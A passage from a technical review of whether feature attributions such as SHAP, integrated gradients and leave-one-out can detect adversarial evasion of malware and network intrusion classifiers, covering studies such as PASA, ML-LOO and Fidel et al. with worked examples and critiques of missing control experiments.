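Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions of a random group of features and the change in the score when those features are set to baseline values. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution vector among nearby inputs with the same predicted class. The university's security analysts chose five features, and the last row gives the share of them that rank at the top of the vector.

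The sensitivity result matters most because a second-stage detector would raise false alarms if harmless variation changed the attribution vector. But Kalakoti and colleagues' formula doesn't adjust for the size of the attributions, so a method that produces smaller numbers has an advantage. They also tested no adversarial inputs, and their features are properties of alerts, such as how often a rule fires and how similar an alert is to earlier ones, rather than flow statistics.

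El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) examined four traffic datasets, including CIC-IDS2017, in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They address the network version of the hybrid problem, in which filling in absent features can produce a flow whose average packet length exceeds its maximum, or one that has TCP flags although it doesn't use TCP. A query is valid if it breaks no such rules. They prove that if two classifiers respond identically to every valid query, an attribution method that makes only valid queries gives both the same vector. The guarantee no longer applies if an invalid query influences the result, so a retrained base classifier could give the same verdicts as the original on all valid traffic and still produce different attributions. The audit did not measure how often standard methods make invalid queries.

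Each attribution method was tested with both standard and protocol-aware settings, and the results were compared. The protocol-aware versions of LIME and KernelSHAP repair each generated flow so that it obeys the protocol's rules. Those of TreeSHAP and DeepExplainer use a background set of benign traffic but don't repair flows. Those of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT replace the baseline of zeros with a real training example near the decision threshold.

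SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT returned the same top features on every repeated run, but LIME did not. Under standard settings, LIME's top features on NSL-KDD overlapped by 15% to 23% between runs, depending on the classifier. The overlap under those settings was perfect in six of the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier, but in those six it averaged 57.5% under protocol-aware settings. A second-stage detector that used LIME could therefore reach different decisions about the same flow on different runs.

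On neural networks, SHAP was the most faithful method (0.63), followed by integrated gradients (0.57), DeepLIFT (0.51) and LIME (0.28). Kalakoti and colleagues had found DeepLIFT far ahead and integrated gradients last. The two groups used different data, networks and faithfulness formulas, so neither ranking can be relied on for a third system. Switching to protocol-aware settings alone also changed the first ranking, raising DeepLIFT to second place (0.54) and lowering LIME's score to −0.07.

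Different methods also gave very different vectors. Across all pairs of configurations, the average rank correlation between attributions was 0.26 to 0.31, depending on the dataset. Some pairs also used different classifiers, but even on the same neural network, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137 on NSL-KDD. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had correlations above 0.91 on the three datasets for which El-Mahmoud and colleagues list this pair, when both used the training example near the threshold as their baseline. The shared baseline may have contributed as much to these high correlations as the similarity of the formulas.

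The baseline also affected how far an attack moved the attribution vector. El-Mahmoud and colleagues applied their smallest FGSM attack, repaired the results to obey the rules, and compared each vector with the original by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. DeepLIFT's similarity was 0.204 with a baseline of zeros and 0.810 with the training example. They count high similarity as a strength because an analyst wants a stable explanation. A second-stage detector needs the vector to move under attack but not under harmless changes of the same size, which the audit didn't test.

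Computing time also depended heavily on the settings. On neural networks, switching from standard settings to the protocol-aware versions raised the time per explanation from 0.01 to 6.7 milliseconds for DeepLIFT, from 0.7 to 54.6 for integrated gradients, from 65 to 829 for SHAP and from 92 to 1,691 for LIME. For SHAP on XGBoost, the time rose from 0.1 milliseconds to almost two seconds. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report the hardware, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times, but at two seconds per flow a detector could check only a small sample of the traffic on a busy network.

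## How evasion changes an attribution profile

A second-stage detector can work only if evasion leaves an attribution pattern that is rare in ordinary software. The simplest candidate pattern comes from attacks that add benign features and leave the malicious ones in place. The malicious features still raise the score, so a low total requires large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel.

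### Large contributions that nearly cancel

In an example with invented weights, a linear classifier on Drebin features adds a constant bias of −1.0 to every score and flags apps that score above 0. A malicious app has three features with weights of +2.0, +1.2 and +0.8, so its score is 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. The app's author adds five components common in legitimate apps, each with a weight of −0.7. This lowers the score by 3.5 to −0.5, so the classifier labels the app benign.

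With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are the weights of the features present. The bias gets no attribution because an empty app has it too. The absolute values of the attributions add up to 7.5, the gross attribution. With their signs, they add up to 0.5, the net attribution. The gross-to-net ratio, which ignores the sign of the net, is 15.

| App | Score | Gross | Net | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
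| Original malware (+2.0, +1.2, +0.8) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| The same with 5 benign features added | −0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 15 |
| The same with 20 benign features added | −11.0 | 18.0 | −10.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary benign app (+0.4, −0.7, −0.7) | −2.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| Borderline benign app (+0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The borderline benign app and the malware with five added features have the same score, but the benign app's ratio is 1, so in this example the attributions distinguish two apps that the score alone can't.

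An attacker can also lower the ratio by adding more features than evasion requires. Adding twenty makes the ratio equal to that of the ordinary benign app, but the gross attribution is ten times as large. A detector that also used gross attribution might therefore still flag the app, although a large legitimate app can have a high gross attribution too.

The ratio also depends on the baseline. Suppose each of the five common components appears in half of the background apps, the features with positive weights appear in none, and the ordinary benign app has two of the five components. If the baseline is the background average, a component contributes −0.35 when present and +0.35 when absent. The evasive app then has a gross of 5.75 and a net of 2.25, a ratio of 2.6. The ordinary benign app has a gross of 2.15 and a net of 0.75, a ratio of 2.9. Changing only the baseline has given the evasive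 app the lower ratio instead of the higher one.

### The closed form for a single-layer network

A single-layer network computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a function *H*, such as the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability. For these networks, integrated gradients have an exact formula:

*φᵢ* = [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*)] × *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) / *D*, where *D* = Σ *wⱼ*(*xⱼ* − *bⱼ*).

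The first factor is the change in score from the baseline to the input. The rest is feature *i*'s share of the change in the weighted sum. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, gave the formula, and Bhusal and colleagues derive it in the PASA paper. The derivation takes four steps:

1. At any point on the line from the baseline to the input, the slope of the score for feature *i* is *wᵢH*′(*z*), where *z* is the weighted sum at that point.
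2. Along the line, *z* changes at the constant rate *D*, so the score changes at the rate *H*′(*z*) × *D*.
3. The total change in score is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), so the integral of *H*′(*z*) along the line is [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*)] / *D*, provided *D* isn't zero.
4. Multiplying this integral by *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*), which is constant along the line, gives the formula.

In the worked example with a baseline of zeros, the logistic function gives the empty app a probability of 0.269 and the evasive app 0.378. The difference is 0.109 and *D* is 0.5, so each attribution is its feature's weight times 0.217. The ratio is still 15 because *H* only rescales the whole vector.

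PASA uses a different profile. It adds random noise to an input and measures how much the logits and the attribution vector each change. Bhusal and colleagues argue from the closed form that the change in attributions is proportional to the change in score. This is an approximation that treats a multiplier as constant even though it depends on the noise. Suppose a linear classifier gives two features a weight of 1 each, and the noise adds 0.1 to one feature and subtracts 0.1 from the other. The score stays the same, but the attributions change by 0.2 in total.

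For a linear classifier, both of PASA's measurements depend on the noise and the weights but not on the input, except that PASA scales the noise to the range of the input's values. The noise test would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether someone had altered the input. Whatever PASA detects in deep networks must come from their nonlinearity, and the closed form doesn't cover networks with several layers.

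For deeper networks, completeness still guarantees that the sum of the attributions falls with the score, but no theorem determines which features account for the fall or whether the new pattern looks unusual.

### Observations on deep networks

In a nonlinear model, a small edit can change the attributions of features that the attacker left unchanged. In the earlier example of two redundant features, removing one raises the leave-one-out attribution of the other from 0 to 1, while the score stays at 1. Changes like this can be common near a decision boundary, where small edits have large effects on the predicted probabilities.

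Yang and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to alter images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They measured the spread of each image's leave-one-out attributions by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Most altered images had a wider spread than a typical natural image. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks tend to push inputs into an unstable region of the decision surface. They also found that the signal weakened when the attack continued until the classifier was confident in its wrong answer. Low confidence could explain part of the effect, since they computed attributions from probabilities rather than logits.

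Testing for a wider spread worked poorly in a second evaluation. Bhusal and colleagues applied the same test to CIFAR-10 images, using integrated gradients instead of leave-one-out. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on a ResNet, a common type of image network, the test had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Whether noise affects adversarial inputs more or less than clean ones can depend on the data. Bhusal and colleagues found that noise changed the logits and attributions of adversarial images more than those of clean images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but less on the photographs in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They suggest that adversarial photographs often lie far from the decision boundary, in regions without training data. This differs from Yang and colleagues' conjecture, although the two groups also used different attack settings.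 A threshold that works on one kind of data could therefore flag clean inputs instead of adversarial ones on another.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) ranked 39 features by their SHAP values on clean and attacked network flows from CIC-IoT2023. The time between packets rose from 33rd place to 2nd under FGSM and 4th under PGD. Total size rose from 20th to 3rd under FGSM and 9th under PGD. The top feature, Number, stayed first under both attacks.

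These rankings describe whole sets of flows, so they don't show how reliably a single flow stands out. The values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, even though the second-stage detector missed different numbers of samples from the two attacks, so one column is probably a copying error. The attacks also edit feature vectors directly, and some of the changes might be just as visible in the raw values. For example, Telnet rose from 37th to 10th under PGD, which can alter the Telnet feature itself.

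Making the base classifier more robust could weaken the signal. Chalasani and colleagues prove that for single-layer networks, training for stable attributions is equivalent to adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked inputs. A classifier trained this way may resist more attacks, but its attributions may also change less when an attack succeeds. This effect on attributions is an inference, because they measured how concentrated attributions were and did not test a second-stage detector.

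### What attributions can add to the raw features

Since the raw features determine the attributions once the base classifier and the method are fixed, the data-processing inequality from information theory gives

*I*(*Y*; *φ*(*x*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *x*),

where *Y* records whether someone altered the input and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The best possible detector on attributions can't outperform the best possible detector on raw features. A method that samples at random, such as KernelSHAP, only adds randomness unrelated to *Y*, so the inequality still holds.

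For a linear model with a baseline of zeros, each feature's attribution is its value multiplied by its weight. Dividing the attribution by the weight recovers the value, unless the weight is zero. Suppose an automatic evasion tool adds the same unusual string to every app, and the base classifier gives that string zero weight. A detector trained on raw features could learn to recognise the tool by the string, but the string's attribution would always be zero.

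The gross-to-net ratio can also be computed without attribution software in this case. For yes/no features, the gross is Σ |*wᵢ*|*xᵢ* and the net is Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, both weighted sums of the raw features. To flag every app with a ratio above 5, a detector checks two linear conditions, that the gross exceeds 5 times the net and that it exceeds −5 times the net. A small neural network on raw features could represent this rule exactly.

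Learning the rule from examples is harder. With 10,000 Drebin features, the network would have to estimate thousands of weights, perhaps from a few hundred evasive samples. The base classifier has already estimated these weights from a much larger collection of ordinary malware and benign apps, and attributions provide that information to the second-stage detector. This is the most plausible advantage of attributions, and it should shrink as the number of evasive training samples grows.

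### The missing control experiment

Testing for this advantage requires training the same second-stage detector separately on four inputs: the attribution vector, the raw features, the base classifier's score alone, and the hidden activations, which are the outputs of the base network's internal layers. All four versions need the same samples and tuning effort, and they should be compared at the same false positive rate.

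If the score alone works as well as the attributions, the detector has probably learned only that evasive samples tend to have borderline scores. If the raw features work as well, the operator can skip the attribution step and the computation it requires. Hidden activations also take little extra computation, because the base classifier already produces them. LightGBM has no hidden layers, but the leaf that a file reaches in each tree could be used instead. A linear classifier has no hidden activations, so the comparison has only three versions.

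The evasive samples should come from real programs or valid traffic, since impossible feature values would give the raw-feature version an easy advantage. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of training data would show whether the attribution version's lead shrinks as expected.

No published study on malware or network traffic appears to have compared a detector trained on feature attributions with the same detector trained on raw features. Sharma and colleagues' detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs and flags those it reproduces badly. They trained it on SHAP vectors and compared it with an adversarially trained model, but did not report results for the same autoencoder trained on the 39 raw flow features, which would have been more informative.

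A partial version exists for other tabular data. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) applies anomaly detection to raw feature values and, separately, to SHAP values. Both methods compare an input with clean samples of the class that the base classifier predicted. The experiments use four tree-based classifiers and seven attack strategies, on data about hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmission. They were designed to rate how detectable each attack is, so they don't isolate what attributions add.

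Image research offers indirect comparisons. Bhusal and colleagues tested several detectors trained only on clean images, using the same 14 combinations of attack and strength. MagNet measures how badly an autoencoder reproduces the raw pixels, TWS measures how much noise changes the predicted probabilities, and U-LOO measures the spread of the attributions. PASA combines changes in logits and attributions. The table gives each detector's average AUC. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

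| Data and base classifier | MagNet (pixels) | TWS (probabilities) | U-LOO (attributions) | PASA (logits and attributions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

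The detector that used raw pixels outperformed the one that used attribution spread in four of the six settings, and both failed on ImageNet. But the detectors differ in much more than their input, so we can't tell from the table how much attributions help.

Bhusal and colleagues' test of PASA's two parts is closer to a control because both parts use the same noise and the same kind of threshold. On CIFAR-10, the change in logits worked better with a VGG network, and the change in attributions worked better with a ResNet, where it nearly matched the full method. They performed about equally on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, combining them worked much better than using either alone, which suggests that attributions can add something useful to logits, at least on images. The test did not include raw pixels or hidden activations.

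*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) computes SHAP values for a network's last hidden layer instead of its input, and trains a second neural network on them as a detector. It omits a simple control, which is to train the same detector on the layer's activations. On CIFAR-10, the layer has 64 activations and the network distinguishes ten classes, which gives 640 SHAP values. If these explain the logits, each one is an activation minus its background average, multiplied by a fixed weight. All 640 values are then shifted and rescaled copies of the 64 activations, and the detector could learn that transformation in its first layer.

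Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.966, but they don't report how well it works on the 64 activations themselves. They list an earlier activation-based detector that had an average AUC of 0.855 on CIFAR-10, but it was tested with different attacks and a weaker base classifier. They also list a method that applied statistical tests to raw inputs. Its datasets included Drebin, and it detected 99% of FGSM samples on MNIST.

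Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, trained a detector on hidden activations alone. Using only the first layer's outputs, it detected 99.0% of adversarial images, which left little room for attributions to improve the detection rate. They also print a false positive rate of 99.1%, which would make the detector useless and is probably a mistake. They added gradients because an attack on the classifier and the detector together succeeded nearly every time. They argue that existing attacks of this kind can't be applied directly to the combined detector, but they report no test of an attack adapted to it. Yang and colleagues consider the combined detector vulnerable to such an attack.

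### Attacks that leave the profile unchanged

Near-cancellation occurs only if the malicious features stay in place. Suppose the attacker in the worked example hides the features with weights of +2.0 and +1.2 and adds nothing. Only the +0.8 remains, so the score is −0.2 and the app passes as benign. The gross and net attributions are both 0.8, so their ratio is 1. Replacing a suspicious function call with an equivalent that has no weight in the classifier has the same effect. These edits are harder than additions, but a detector based on cancellation would miss them.

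An attacker can also imitate a whole benign program, for example by inserting malicious code into a large legitimate app. The host app's features can then far outweigh the malicious ones, as in the example with twenty added features. If the feature extractor captures none of the malicious code, the altered app has the same features as the host, and therefore the same attributions.

Small changes spread over many features can also be hard to detect. PASA works best against attacks that limit only the largest change to any one pixel, so the total change can still be large. PASA's AUC on a CIFAR-10 ResNet was 0.59 against a version of PGD that limits the total (Euclidean) size of the change. The other four detectors scored between 0.38 and 0.55.

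An attacker who knows about the second-stage detector can target the attribution profile too. Bhusal and colleagues modified PGD to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier while keeping the attributions close to those of the original image. The attack fooled the classifier every time. It also lowered PASA's AUC from 0.98 to 0.75, although the altered and original attribution maps overlapped by only 43% on average. Keeping the logits close to the original instead lowered the AUC to 0.76, and keeping both close lowered it to 0.69.

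Bhusal and colleagues report that attacking the attributions takes about 400 times as long as ordinary PGD, 26 seconds per image instead of 0.065. But the attack on the logits took 0.32 seconds and was nearly as effective. Malware authors would have a somewhat different task. The original file's attributions are those of malware, so they would need to make them match those of a typical benign program while keeping the malicious code working. The image experiments didn't test this.

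## Detectors trained on labelled clean and evasive samples

A supervised second-stage detector learns from examples of both clean and evasive inputs. Its designer doesn't have to guess which attribution profile evasion will produce, because the training algorithm searches for whatever pattern separates the two sets. However, the evasive examples must come from attacks the defender already knows and can run.

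### The training procedure

1. Collect clean samples and set some aside for testing. Each altered sample should stay on the same side of the split as its original, or the test set will contain near-copies of the training data.
2. Run known attacks against the base classifier and keep the altered inputs that fool it.
3. Compute an attribution vector for every clean and evasive sample, with the same method, baseline and explained class throughout.
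4. Train a second classifier on these vectors, or on profiles derived from them, with clean samples labelled 0 and evasive samples labelled 1.
5. Choose a threshold using clean samples that played no part in the training. For a false positive rate of 1%, this is the score that 1% of them exceed.

The last step needs many clean samples. With 1,000 samples, a measured false positive rate of 1% means ten false positives, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. That is too few samples to establish a rate of 0.1%, one of the levels at which Anderson and Roth evaluated the EMBER classifier.

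### SHAP values from the last hidden layer

Two designs from 2019, both tested on images, established the supervised approach. Fidel and colleagues started from the distinction between robust and non-robust features. A robust feature, such as the wheels of a car, changes only if the image changes a lot. Non-robust features are subtle patterns that predict the class well, but a small edit can reverse them. If attacks mostly alter non-robust features, the attributions of an altered image should combine parts of two classes.

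Fidel and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a car altered so that the classifier labels it a cat. Unaltered car images had five distinctive rows of SHAP values. The altered image kept two of those rows and gained part of a cluster of positive values typical of cats. They call their interpretation of this example speculative.

The detector uses the last hidden layer because its neurons represent higher-level features than pixels do. DeepExplainer computes 640 SHAP values from a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and 1,280 from a smaller network on MNIST with 128 neurons in that layer. The second-stage detector is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 neurons.

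To generate evasive images, Fidel and colleagues repeatedly and randomly chose an image, an attack, its settings and a wrong target class. They kept the result only if the base classifier assigned it to the target class. The attacks included FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the base classifier | 93.39% | 99.25% |
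| Training samples, clean / evasive | 19,463 / 10,134 | 27,239 / 26,500 |
| Test samples, clean / evasive | 9,339 / 7,995 | 9,910 / 9,679 |
| AUC, all attacks in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUC, tested attack held out of training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

The paper describes the detection rates for most attacks as high at a 5% false positive rate, but plots them instead of giving the numbers in the text.

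The clean test set may have made the task easier. It contains 9,339 of the 10,000 images in the standard CIFAR-10 test set, probably the ones that the base classifier got right. Images that a classifier gets wrong without any attack often lie near a decision boundary, where they could resemble altered images. Leaving them out would lower the measured false positive rate. A malware evaluation that did the same would exclude legitimate programs that the base classifier misclassifies.

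The design may also lose some of its advantage with fewer classes. An image classifier with ten classes gives ten SHAP values per neuron, and an altered image can show an unusual combination of two classes. A malware classifier usually has two classes, and the attributions of their probabilities differ only in sign, so each neuron gives one independent value.

### Attribution spread at many neurons

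ML-LOO, the other 2019 design, began as a threshold on the interquartile range of an image's leave-one-out attributions. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation, which gave similar results.

This threshold works poorly when the classifier is confident in its wrong answer. The attributions are differences between probabilities, and a probability near 1 barely changes, so almost all the attributions of a confidently misclassified image are close to zero. Their spread can then be similar to that of an ordinary image.

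The solution in ML-LOO is to measure the spread inside the network too. An altered image has nearly the same pixels as its original, but the output layer assigns it confidently to another class. Yang and colleagues argue that its internal representation moves away from that of the original gradually, layer by layer, so the middle layers should still contain signs of uncertainty. For a neuron *n* with output *fₙ*, the attribution of pixel *i* is

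*φₙ,ᵢ* = *fₙ*(*x*) − *fₙ*(*x* with pixel *i* masked).

The interquartile range of these attributions over all pixels gives one number per neuron, *sₙ*. A logistic regression then combines them:

probability that the image is adversarial = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β₀* − Σ *βₙsₙ*)).

The weights *βₙ* also correct for differences in scale between the neurons' outputs. Using additional layers requires no more evaluations of the base classifier, because every evaluation with a masked pixel already produces the outputs of all hidden neurons.

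For each attack and base classifier, Yang and colleagues altered 2,000 correctly classified test images. They trained the detector on 1,000 of these and their originals, and tested it on the other 1,000 and their originals. The six attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, the Boundary attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The Boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions, and JSMA changes as few pixels as possible.

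On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUC was between 0.981 and 0.999 for all six attacks, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate ranged from 46% for JSMA to 96% for PGD. The gap between AUC and detection rate was wider on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, another image network. Against Carlini-Wagner, the detector had an AUC of 0.958 but caught only 7% of altered images at a 1% false positive rate and 66% at 5%.

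### What happens when confidence varies

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the detector depended on how confident the base classifier was. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker can set the margin by which the logit of the wrong class must exceed that of the right one. They trained a new detector on attacks with margins drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, which gave the altered images roughly the same range of confidence as clean ones. They tested it on new images with the same mix of margins, and on images with margins of 0 and 50.

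| Training images | Test images | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (margin 0) | Low confidence | 0.995 | 86% | 98% |
| Mixed (margins 1 to 29) | Low confidence | 0.711 | 12% | 21% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 0.840 | 25% | 42% |
| Mixed | High confidence (margin 50) | 0.988 | 87% | 94% |

The first row comes from the main experiment, whose margin isn't stated. An older detector included for comparison scores the same in that experiment and the low-confidence test, so both almost certainly used the same altered images.

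The first and third rows suggest that confidence provided much of the signal in the main experiment. When the classifier was as confident on the altered images as on the clean ones, the detection rate at 5% false positives fell from 98% to 42%. Some signal remained, as ML-LOO still had an AUC of 0.840 on the mixed images, well above the 0.620 to 0.649 of three comparison detectors that use hidden-layer outputs without attributions.

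The second row is more surprising, because the extra layers were meant to help with high-confidence attacks and the detector is now weak on low-confidence ones. The mixed training set had no images with a margin of 0, but it had none with a margin of 50 either, so a gap in the training data doesn't fully explain the weakness. Similarly, a detector trained on PGD attacks of mixed strength had an AUC of 0.996 on strong attacks and 0.767 on weak ones.

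For malware, these results mean the training set should include both files that barely pass the base classifier's threshold and files that pass it by a wide margin. An attacker can produce either kind, and automatic tools often stop as soon as the verdict changes.

### A later test of the single-layer threshold

Bhusal and colleagues retested the original threshold in 2024, without the additional layers or the logistic regression. Its average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.51 and 0.61 on the two CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, the AUC ranged from 0.40 against the weakest BIM attack to 0.99 against PGD.

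Switching from leave-one-out to integrated gradients may have weakened the detector, because Yang and colleagues reported that leave-one-out worked best of the attribution methods they tried. The new test also omits the part of ML-LOO that produced the best results, so it isn't a failed replication of the supervised detector.

High confidence doesn't fully explain the low scores. The new test included a Carlini-Wagner attack with confidence set to zero. According to Yang and colleagues, this is the easiest case for a spread threshold. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the threshold detected 7.3% of these images on the ResNet and 9.3% on the VGG network, little better than flagging images at random. Either the spread of attributions depends heavily on the attribution method, or the original finding doesn't hold for other networks and attack settings.

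Bhusal and colleagues also applied the threshold to network flows from CIC-IDS2017. The base classifier was a neural network that separated attacks from benign traffic with 99.04% accuracy. The AUC for detecting adversarial samples ranged from 0.63 against Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to 0.76 against BIM. Bhusal and colleagues don't give detection rates at fixed false positive rates for this dataset. The attacks edited feature vectors directly, and they warn that real traffic might not be able to produce the edited vectors.

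### Explanation drift on network traffic

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, applied supervised detection to network traffic. Their data came from TON_IoT, a collection of network flows labelled as normal or as one of nine types of attack. The base classifiers were two recurrent neural networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. Each classifier took five consecutive flows as input and predicted the class of the last one.

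Both networks were 96% accurate on unaltered test data. That figure probably overstates their accuracy on new traffic, because many test windows share flows with training windows. Consecutive windows overlap by four flows, and Maseno and colleagues divided the windows into training and test sets only after creating them. Under FGSM, accuracy fell to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU.

The detector uses explanation drift, the average absolute difference between the SHAP values of an altered window, *x*′, and those of its original, *x*:

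*D*(*x*) = (1/*F*) × Σ |*φᵢ*(*x*) − *φᵢ*(*x*′)|,

where *F* is the number of values in the window. A second measure is the overlap between the highest-ranked features before and after the change. One version of the detector flags a window if the drift is above a threshold or the overlap is below another. The learned version is a logistic regression on six measures, including the average drift, its variability, the largest single change and the overlap.

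Maseno and colleagues compared the two versions on 100 pairs of windows using KernelSHAP, then tested the rule alone on 2,000 samples using GradientExplainer, a faster SHAP estimator for neural networks. All these tests used FGSM.

| Detector and test | Base classifier | AUC | Detection rate | False positive rate on clean traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 100 pairs | LSTM | 0.815 | Not reported | Not reported |
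| Rule, 100 pairs | GRU | 0.752 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Learned, 100 pairs | LSTM | 0.884 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Learned, 100 pairs | GRU | 0.871 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rule, 2,000 samples | LSTM | 0.705 | 72.1% | Not reported |
| Rule, 2,000 samples | GRU | 0.732 | 71.4% | Not reported |

The learned version had the higher AUC in both small tests, but there is no result for it on the larger sample. The rule's AUC was lower in the larger test, and the change of SHAP estimator may have contributed. KernelSHAP used only 100 feature subsets. If a flow has more than 20 features, a window of five flows has more than 100 values, so the regression inside KernelSHAP has more coefficients to estimate than subsets.

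The last column is empty because the experiment doesn't contain clean traffic as a separate class. In the 100-pair test, Maseno and colleagues altered every window, then counted it as adversarial if the classifier's verdict changed and put it in the other class if it didn't. The figures for the larger test imply the same arrangement, because the share of adversarial samples works out at about 37% for the LSTM and 47% for the GRU, almost exactly the rates at which FGSM changed those classifiers' verdicts. The rule flagged 15.5% of the unchanged-verdict samples for the LSTM and 13.9% for the GRU, but these rates don't measure how often it would flag clean traffic.

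A verdict can also change without an evasion, when the classifier mistakes one type of attack for another or normal traffic for an attack. Under FGSM, the share of normal windows that the GRU recognised fell from almost 100% to 71%, so some of the samples counted as adversarial were false alarms from the base classifier.

The biggest obstacle to using the method is that measuring drift requires the original version of each altered input. An intrusion detector receives only the traffic the attacker sends, so it can't make the comparison. The experiment provides evidence that SHAP values change more when the verdict changes than when it doesn't, but a working detector would have to recognise unusual SHAP values without seeing the originals.

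The attack also takes place in feature space. Maseno and colleagues converted categories to integers and applied FGSM to the resulting vectors. Shifting a category code by a fraction gives a value that no category has, so a simple validity check could detect it without attributions.

### Attacks missing from the training set

A supervised detector may recognise only the attacks in its training set. Yang and colleagues tested this by training ML-LOO on Carlini-Wagner images alone and applying it to the other five attacks. The table compares the results on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with those of detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

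| Tested attack | AUC, same attack in training | AUC, only Carlini-Wagner in training | Detected at 1% false positives, same / Carlini-Wagner | Detected at 5% false positives, same / Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 0.992 | 89% / 72% | 96% / 96% |
| Boundary | 0.997 | 0.994 | 92% / 82% | 99% / 97% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.984 | 46% / 45% | 82% / 91% |
| PGD, mixed strengths | 0.953 | 0.879 | 60% / 21% | 77% / 48% |
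| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.796 | 82% / 4% | 99% / 14% |

(For PGD, the comparison is with the mixed-strength experiment. The scores of another detector suggest that the transfer test used those images.)

Detection carried over well to DeepFool, Boundary and JSMA, but poorly to PGD and very poorly to FGSM. The first three are designed to keep the change small and tend to stop soon after the classification changes, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does at low confidence. FGSM and PGD work within a fixed limit per pixel and can push an image well past the decision boundary. The detector had probably learned to recognise images just beyond the boundary rather than altered images in general.

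When detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner were tested on FGSM, Yang and colleagues' detector, ML-LOO, detected 14% of the altered images at a 5% false positive rate, while the three comparison detectors detected 17% to 22%. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner can detect unknown attacks, and that ML-LOO has a clear advantage at low false positive rates. Neither conclusion holds for FGSM at the thresholds an operator would want.

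Fidel and colleagues' seemingly much better results show that their detector can handle variations on attacks it was trained on, but not that it can handle a new kind of attack. Holding out an attack barely changed their AUC, but they held out only one combination of algorithm and distance measure at a time. When they tested PGD with a limit on Euclidean distance, for example, the training set could still include both PGD with a limit on the largest change to any pixel and BIM, which works almost the same way.

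Training on several attacks probably helped too, because Fidel and colleagues always did so, while Yang and colleagues trained on one. Detectors can also transfer well without attributions. Fidel and colleagues' review of earlier work includes a statistical test on logits, developed using one form of PGD, that detected 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images at a 4.8% false positive rate. It also includes a detector trained on hidden activations that did much worse on attacks outside its training set.

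Attacks on malware classifiers differ from each other more than these image attacks do. Some add unused content to a file, which can leave large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. Others rewrite the working code, which can remove the positive contributions altogether. A demanding test would train the detector on one of these kinds of attack and test it on the other. A less demanding test, closer to what Fidel and colleagues did, would use several tools that all append content, holding one out of training and testing on it.

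Fidel and colleagues suggest treating the detector like antivirus software and updating it regularly as new attacks appear. That would help against attacks in wide use, but the defender would first have to obtain samples of them. Bhusal and colleagues consider the need for adversarial samples a major limitation of supervised detectors, and object that ML-LOO trains a separate detector for each attack. Combining attacks in one training set avoids the need for separate detectors, but the defender still has to know which attacks to include.

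### Attackers who know about the detector

The detection rates above come from attacks aimed only at the base classifier. Bhusal and colleagues point out that adversarial inputs can also fool a trained detector. An attacker who knows about the second-stage detector can look for an input that gets past both models, and these rates give little indication of how well the detector would perform against such an attack.

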